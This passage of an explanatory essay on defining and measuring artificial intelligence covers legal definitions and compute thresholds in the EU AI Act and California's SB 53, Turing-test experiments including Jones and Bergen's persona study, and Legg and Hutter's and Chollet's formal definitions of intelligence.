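| Generating output | 42 |
| Imitating a human attribute, usually intelligence | 36 |
| Objectives | 33 |
| No definition at all | 32 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A particular technique, such as neural networks | 17 |

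Thirty-two documents don't define AI. Of the 68 that do, more than half (36) use people as a standard. Weitzel objects that such wording includes weak programs that seem human, such as ELIZA, and misses powerful ones that don't. He also found that definitions mentioning human qualities were somewhat less likely to mention outputs, which he connects to the old division between defining AI by how it thinks and by what it does.

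Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a cheap calculator, or even a sundial. The sundial qualifies because some definitions accept any "engineered" system, and people design sundials on astronomical principles. This shows that the wording does not exclude such objects, but it is weaker evidence of how a court would rule. Weitzel often gives a word its widest dictionary sense, while judges normally consider what a law is for.

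Many of the 32 documents are declarations or strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, under which nobody can be fined. A missing definition is more serious in a binding rule, and Weitzel found some of those too, for example in China. His survey is not a random sample, and its appendix includes some bills, such as Canada's C-27, that had only reached parliament, although he meant to include only adopted policies.

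Weitzel concludes that a universal legal definition is probably impossible. He advises lawmakers to decide in each field whether they would rather cover too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, because missing a weapon could be disastrous. A law on telemarketing can be narrow, because the harm from a few extra calls is small compared with the cost of making every app developer comply. Lawmakers can also regulate something other than the system, such as the companies, the computing infrastructure or the harm itself.

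He also makes smaller suggestions, such as replacing "inference" with "machine learning". Of the four systems above, this would exclude the calculator and the minimax engine and include the modern chatbot. It would also include the shop owner's regression, since the program fits the line to data. Even with the clearer term, lawmakers would still have to decide how much learning is enough.

### Whether broad wording works

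Lawmakers probably leave such definitions broad on purpose, because technology changes faster than statutes and a narrow list of techniques soon goes out of date. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, declined to give a single definition in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics because any definition would have to change over time. New Zealand's charter on government algorithms also has no technical definition. Under it, agencies are meant to focus on algorithms that could do serious harm.

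Most duties in the EU's Act depend on what a system is for, so the definition of AI does not have to determine on its own which systems are regulated. A program can count as AI and still have few or no obligations. For example, using an AI system to plan a garden does not require the safeguards that apply to using one to screen job applicants. Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the definition is broad and that its application depends on how each system works in practice. Courts apply terms like "reasonable care" in much the same way, by looking at the facts of each case.

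This defence works well for harmless uses but less well for lending, hiring and policing, where the use is high-risk and the definition determines whether the duties apply. Institutions in these fields often use simple statistical models, which are the borderline cases. If a regression is exempt and a neural network is not, a bank could avoid the Act by choosing the older method, even if both reject the same applicants.

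Uncertainty also makes it harder for companies to comply. Data Protection Report, written by lawyers with business clients, complains that Article 3(1) leaves many questions open and that Recital 12 does not fully resolve them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticised the guidelines, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the day after the Commission approved them.

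Weitzel goes further and argues that vague law is driving investors and products away from Europe. His evidence is thin. He cites private investment in AI in Europe, which flattened in 2021, when much else could have affected it, and companies that held back products, including Apple. But in 2024 Apple blamed a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, for delaying its AI features. It is easier to accept that vague definitions raise legal costs than that they explain where companies invest.

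### Counting operations instead

Some laws avoid arguments about intelligence by regulating according to a measurable quantity, usually training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU does this for one category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations on numbers in decimal form. The European Commission can change this threshold.

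California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps a broad, OECD-style definition of an AI model but relies mainly on a numerical threshold to determine which models it covers. The law concerns "frontier" models, general-purpose ones trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also combines training compute with a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure a model's abilities.

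A compute threshold is an operational definition, and in principle two engineers with the same records should reach the same answer. They still have to know what to count. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a model's main training run as six times the number of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of pieces of text it trains on. For a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion pieces of text:

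6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just below California's threshold. Suppose the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, and the law covers the model. The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data.

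On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post mainly about measuring models by how well they predict text. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure is therefore comparable with California's count, and most of the year's Claude models appear to fall below the state's threshold for a frontier model.

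SB 53 can still cover Anthropic itself, because it treats a company as a frontier developer once it has trained one model above the threshold. A commenter in the same discussion expects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the law's main safety and transparency duties concern frontier models, so they may not apply to a capable model below the threshold, even when its developer is covered. The same model could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

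Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion. The Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him saying that much of AI's recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. He said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic once supported 10^26 as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to burden competitors.

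Signs of the problem had appeared earlier. In March 2025 Willison quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that its Sonnet 3.7 model would not count as a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute in its initial training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Compute gives a total order of training runs, and even a ratio scale, since 10^26 operations are exactly ten times 10^25, but it does not rank models by ability.

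Training compute also doesn't include the computing a model does after a user asks a question. Weitzel's example is OpenAI's o1, which improved on earlier models largely by computing for longer before it answered. Thresholds based on money go out of date even faster. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed several leading ones on some tests, with a stated training cost of about $5.5 million.

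Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the capable Claude models, but also older, weaker models whose developers used computing power less efficiently. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again as training methods improved.

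## Turing's test and the human as the standard

The amount of compute used to train a model does not measure what the model can do. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its behaviour. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing set the question aside because answering it by studying how people commonly use "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced it with what he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test.

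1. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator asks them whatever he or she likes. They reply in typed messages, so their voices don't give them away.
3. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator choose correctly.
4. The interrogator says which is the man and which is the woman.
5. A machine takes the man's place, and they play again.

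Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with the man, so the pass mark depends on how often men succeed in the same game. Most later versions drop the man and woman and have a judge try to tell a machine from a person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate particular people, points out that this was a forecast, though people often quote it as the pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing was more cautious, saying a machine would need at least 100 years to pass.

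The typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is too low by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but a machine that added instantly and perfectly would reveal that it wasn't human. He did consider it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. He therefore meant passing the test as evidence of thinking, but a machine that failed might still be able to think.

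Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition also uses people as the standard, but in a different way. He described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. People determine which tasks count, but a machine may do them by any method and at any speed. Like McCarthy's definition, this one covers calculating machines, which would lose the imitation game at once. Turing's test uses people both as the rival the machine has to match and as the judge of whether it has. Neither man said what intelligence is. Minsky relied on his readers to know which tasks require it, and Turing relied on interrogators to recognise a person by asking questions.

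### The seagull test

The cognitive scientist Robert French replied to Turing with a parable in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). Two philosophers live on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls, and they want a test for flight. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a machine. If they can't tell which is which, they conclude that the machine can fly. Helicopters, jet planes and bats would all fail this test. French concluded that Turing's test is a test for thinking like a human, just as the philosophers' test is one for flying like a seagull.

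Turing had partly conceded this. The radar test does little harm as long as the islanders draw conclusions only from passes, but it misleads them if they decide that a helicopter does not fly because it fails the test.

French also argued that no machine could pass the test without having experienced the world as people do. An interrogator could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, and compare the reply with what people had said in a survey. He thought people answer such questions using associations that only a human life can produce.

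In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the test as a goal for research. They thought it directed effort towards mimicking people, and that a better aim would be to build machines that extend human abilities, as hydraulic power extends human muscles. Their warning is convincing, because making a computer worse at arithmetic is useful only for passing the test. But there is little sign that most researchers had adopted mimicry as a goal, since hardly any of the research that Sweeney counted tried to model people.

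The test influenced the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that critics said the contest encouraged superficial tricks and relied on untrained judges who decided quickly. No program won the $25,000 silver medal, which required fooling half the judges.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best-known claim that a machine has passed Turing's test comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025 and described in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They all took turns as the judge and as the human the judge had to identify. In each game, the judge exchanged messages with a person and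 an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Judges typically sent about four messages to each.

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were each tested with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some recent news and facts about the game. The longer set added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and the 1966 chatbot ELIZA served as baselines.

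| AI system | Judges took it for the human | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Guessing would produce a score of 50%, but judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Removing the persona halved its score. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the persona into the model. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine passed, but they chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so some of the credit belongs to them. The persona, which included an instruction to use slang, doubled GPT-4.5's score without making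 it twice as intelligent.

The scores also do not rank the six systems by intelligence. Of the two baselines, ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, though the difference is too small to mean much. ELIZA is a short script of hand-written rules and is clearly less intelligent than GPT-4o, which can translate and write computer code. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

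Turing's 70% would be a weak pass mark. Online judges identified the person correctly in 73% of their games against ELIZA, barely above the level he forecast. Both language models would have passed by that standard even without the persona.

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and poetry. In this experiment, 61% of games included small talk, and only 12% included questions on knowledge or reasoning. Judges most often explained their choice by citing details of a player's writing style, such as a typo. Choosing a player for not knowing something was one of the more reliable methods. French had expected questions about lived experience to expose a machine, but these were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about love, or the feel of wind on the face, that a language model can easily imitate such writing.

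The experiment showed that a language model with suitable instructions can pass as a human stranger in a short typed conversation, which is useful to fraudsters whether or not the model is intelligent. Jones and Bergen prefer to call the Turing test a measure of humanlikeness. That label needs qualifying, because a machine that behaved exactly like the human players would have won about half its games. GPT-4.5 won more than half because it matched the judges' idea of a person better than many actual people did.

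### Other judges and longer games

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with online judges. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten percentage points lower than they had with online judges in the five-minute games.

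Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result at a university in New Zealand. They set no time limit and kept closer to Turing's rules, including the original game between a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the man and woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. When GPT-4-Turbo played, 36 of 37 interrogators spotted it, so it failed badly by Turing's own rule.

They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. But their games with the computer lasted about fourteen minutes on average, nearly as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, so time alone probably doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model and was instructed to answer in formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang. Their result is good evidence about that model with those instructions, but not about newer models.

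The format of the test matters too. Rahimov and colleagues gave a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a human persona. When people chatted with the model alone for two minutes, 18 of 41 (44%) recognised it as AI. When others questioned it alongside a real person for five minutes, with a bonus for choosing correctly, 22 of 31 (71%) did. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't show which differences helped people recognise the model.

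Judges' beliefs about AI can also mislead them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, since it had probably learned from much less Finnish text. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 of their question-by-question assessments, and only 2 of those were correct.

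The experimenters counted this as a pass because judges did not do significantly better than chance. That rule makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one, since moderately good judges may need more than 36 games to do significantly better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. This gives French's argument some support.

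When judges can't tell a person's writing from a machine's, either the two are alike or the judges are missing the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations by using AI models as judges alongside people. More than 3,800 people took part in the study, in which judges compared pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On an accuracy measure where 0 means guessing, people scored 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's answer and 0.27 at picking out the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks.

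A simple statistical model, using features such as punctuation and typos, separated the human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. People missed most of these differences. GPT-4 also judged poorly, tending to choose its own answer when it had to find the human one. Zhao and colleagues used pairs of texts instead of live conversations, but their result suggests that the same machine could pass with human judges and fail with GPT-5 as judge.

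The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), divides the test into six tasks, including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours. It ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. A system can therefore pass at one task and fail at another, which a single verdict would not show.

### Bias in comparing machines with people

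GPT-4.5 beat real people in most of its Turing-test games, yet nobody concluded that those people lacked a human ability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often compare animals or machines with an idealised picture of human performance. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of human-centred bias in judging language models.

Critics may apply a double standard to mistakes made by people and by language models. If a tired accountant gets a sum wrong, her colleagues blame tiredness rather than conclude that she can't add. If a language model gets it wrong, critics may conclude that it lacks the ability, without checking whether something incidental caused the error. For example, earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they received text in chunks of several letters, so these errors were weak evidence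 about whether they could count. The errors were still a real fault for anyone who needed the letters counted, so a fair comparison has to consider both the cause of an error and its effect on users.

The other bias is to insist that a machine use human methods. A calculator adds in binary, which hardly any person does, but it still adds. There can be good reasons to ask about method, though. A pupil who has memorised last year's exam answers may fail this year's exam, so a teacher has reason to discount her mark. An unusual but reliable way of solving equations gives the teacher no such reason.

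The philosopher Ned Block also argued, in 1981, that a machine's method matters. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. The list would be far too long for anyone to build such a machine, but it would pass the Turing test. Block said it would not be intelligent, because its programmers would have done all the thinking in advance. His objection is hard to dismiss as bias in favor of humans, since it does not rest on the machine's being different from a person.

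Turing's game largely avoids requiring human methods, because the interrogator sees only the answers. But its rules include the double standard about mistakes, since a typo can help a player pass as human, while even a trivial mistake can lose the game if no person would make it.

Defenders of human comparisons reply that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so some reference to them is unavoidable. François Chollet deliberately keeps a human reference in his measure. A definition of intelligence should indeed include people, but a machine isn't necessarily more intelligent because it is more like a person. French's islanders should similarly reject a definition of flight that leaves out seagulls, but they are wrong to reject everything that flies differently.

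The reply also leaves open which people to compare machines with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that AI companies compare their systems with "humans" without saying whether they mean the best person at a task, a random one or an average.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, keep people as the reference but try to specify which people. They grade a question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 scale, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Their data come from particular groups, such as schoolchildren in international tests, so they use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. Those estimates are the weak part of the scheme, since nobody has tested the whole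 world to check them. The paper also uses separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so a machine gets a profile rather than a single rank, even though the standard is humanity as a whole.

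## Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's reply

Anyone who compares machines with people has to choose which people, and which of their abilities. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by seeking a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies and programs without making any of them the standard.

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on 71 existing ones, which they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Of these, 18 came from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Three features recurred: intelligence is a property an agent has as it interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these in one sentence: "Intelligence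 measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They didn't mention learning or understanding because they considered both implied. An agent that couldn't learn would not succeed in many environments.

The sentence fits many of the collected definitions but not all, because Legg and Hutter chose, for good reasons, which ideas to keep. The psychologist Anne Anastasi called intelligence a composite of several abilities that people need to do well in a particular culture, and Howard Gardner tied it to problems and products that some culture values. On either view, there may be no single quantity that means the same thing in every culture. Herbert Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", puts learning ahead of success.

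### The formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history |
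| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
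| Σ (sigma) | An instruction to add up the results |
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence |

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, winning the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

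K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it by repeating one instruction. For a trillion random digits, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition needs a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.

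There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests often reward the same preference. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

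*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The objection is reasonable, since people who write number puzzles choose simple patterns on purpose, but nobody has made sure that the situations an agent will meet are simple.

Deep Blue scores very low under the formula because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank, but thought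 they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments. On the first reference machine, environment 1 has a complexity of 1 bit and environment 2 has a complexity of 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent X's expected reward is 0.4 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. Agent Y's is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2. On a second reference machine, the two complexities are swapped.

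| Reference machine | Agent X | Agent Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.3125 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.425 | Y |
| Second | 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 | 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 | X |

Both agents behave exactly as before in both environments. The swap is possible because machines, like programming languages, differ in what they make easy to write. A task that takes one built-in command in one language may take a page of code in another.

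Legg and Hutter knew about this. They pointed to a theorem that switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. A hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string with a trillion bits of complexity. But in the formula each bit doubles or halves a weight, and the environments with the shortest programs count most. A ten-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and two bits were enough to reverse the ranking of X and Y.

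They conceded that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In the same list of properties, they still described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric" and free of subjective criteria.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was much worse. They proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They also proved that AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero on some machines while other agents score close to 1.

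AIXI's design includes a reference machine, which can stay the same while the machine used for scoring changes. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action brings no reward ever again, and any other first action brings the highest reward forever. Some scoring machines make this environment so easy to describe that it has 99% of the total weight. On such a machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

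This makes the measure subjective because the mathematics doesn't determine which machine to use. The ranking depends on that choice, so two people who agree about everything the agents do can still rank them in opposite orders.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in some environment, there is always a different environment that rewards the second agent's actions and penalizes the first for acting differently. In the first section's example with two tests, dominance was enough to rank system C last. Across all computable environments, it can't rank any agent above another, so the order depends entirely on the weights.

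A defender can answer that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible results, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to define it by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought doesn't exist. Another proposal accepts only machines that a short program can translate to and from a trusted machine, but, as Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the trusted machine.

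### Attempts at a practical test

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even after choosing a machine, because no general procedure computes K. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although they can check for only some patterns. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

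José Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test on related ideas. In his C-Test, the test-taker predicts the next letter in a series. He measured a series' complexity by the running time as well as the length of a program that generates it, which makes the complexity computable. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. Legg and Hutter objected that the test-taker only watches and predicts, while success in the world also requires acting.

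Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) proposed an interactive version, the anytime test. A computer generates environments in which the test-taker acts and collects rewards. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes the test as designed for agents of different levels and speeds of intelligence. The examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

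In a first trial, described in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave versions of the test to people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. Q-learning did about as well as the people. Under the definition, this would make the algorithm about as intelligent as they were. It is more natural to doubt the test, since Q-learning couldn't have read the test's instructions. But doubting it for that reason means using people as the standard, which the definition was meant to avoid.

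Legg and Joel Veness made another attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They ran agents in environments generated by random programs on a simple reference machine, and the agents came out in the expected order. Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem", but took some hope because this was the first and only machine they had tried. The result is encouraging, but a test on one machine can't show that other simple machines would give the same order. The expected order was also the researchers' opinion of which agents were more intelligent.

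### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that Legg and Hutter were wrong to look for an absolute scale. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also argued that AI researchers generally made the mistake of measuring skill. Developers can give a program skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of its more than 100 characters, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

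Chollet uses this to give his own explanation of the AI effect, in which solved problems stop counting as AI. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned other things instead. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because, in Chollet's view, the intelligence behind its chess was its programmers'.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the task required it to go beyond that experience. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

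value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. He also averages over the different courses that training might take. His terms have these meanings:

- The value of the skill is how much the person doing the measuring cares about reaching a given level at the task. Chollet calls it subjective.
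- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training starts.
- Experience is the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives during training. Repeated examples that teach it nothing don't count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

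Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, so an ordinary benchmark given after training would score them equally. For both, the value of the skill is 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. One system needed 0.2 units of experience and the other needed 0.5. The faster learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the slower one scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line labelled "true" or "false". The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The simplest rule that fits past data can therefore fail on new data, which is why Chollet trusts Occam's razor less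 than Legg and Hutter do.

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to everything. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside, so a big enough table of good actions would count as highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter showed that a long enough table of AIXI's early moves scores almost as well as AIXI. By Chollet's definition, the table has hardly any intelligence because it contains every answer before it starts and has nothing left to learn.

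In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent that learns quickly collects more reward in an unfamiliar environment, so their formula also favors fast learners. They object only to including computing resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's main formula also leaves out computing resources, though he allows for versions that include them.

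The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. An old judge who learns slowly but decides hard cases wisely would strike most people as intelligent. Chollet says that his definition isn't the only valid one and that he wants a useful target for research.

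### Why Chollet ties the measure to people

Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. One method can be better than another only for some range of problems, so anyone measuring intelligence has to specify the range.

The theorem doesn't by itself refute Legg and Hutter, because it gives all problems equal weight and they deliberately don't. But like Leike and Hutter's proofs, it implies that agents differ in overall merit only after someone has decided which problems count for more.

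Chollet then argues that human intelligence is specialised too, and compares it to physical fitness. Athletes who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so one could extract a general fitness factor from their results, yet no human body can survive on Venus. Minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. Chollet thinks this is because people evolved to find short routes across a flat landscape.

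If all intelligence has a scope, someone has to pick one, and Chollet says that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He concludes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His case that it is legitimate is convincing, but he doesn't show that it is necessary. An engineer could choose a scope with few human tasks, such as controlling fusion reactors, and measure how efficiently systems learn within it.

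A fair comparison also requires similar priors. A system with less built-in knowledge than a human baby would be at a disadvantage, and one with far more would have an unfair advantage. Chollet takes his list of human priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, which identifies four kinds of innate assumption:

- the world contains objects that hold together, persist and affect one another by contact;
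- some of these objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted;
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on these four assumptions. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, including its size and the colour of every cell. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and the test-taker has to continue the line. In another, the test-taker has to find the shape that appears most often.

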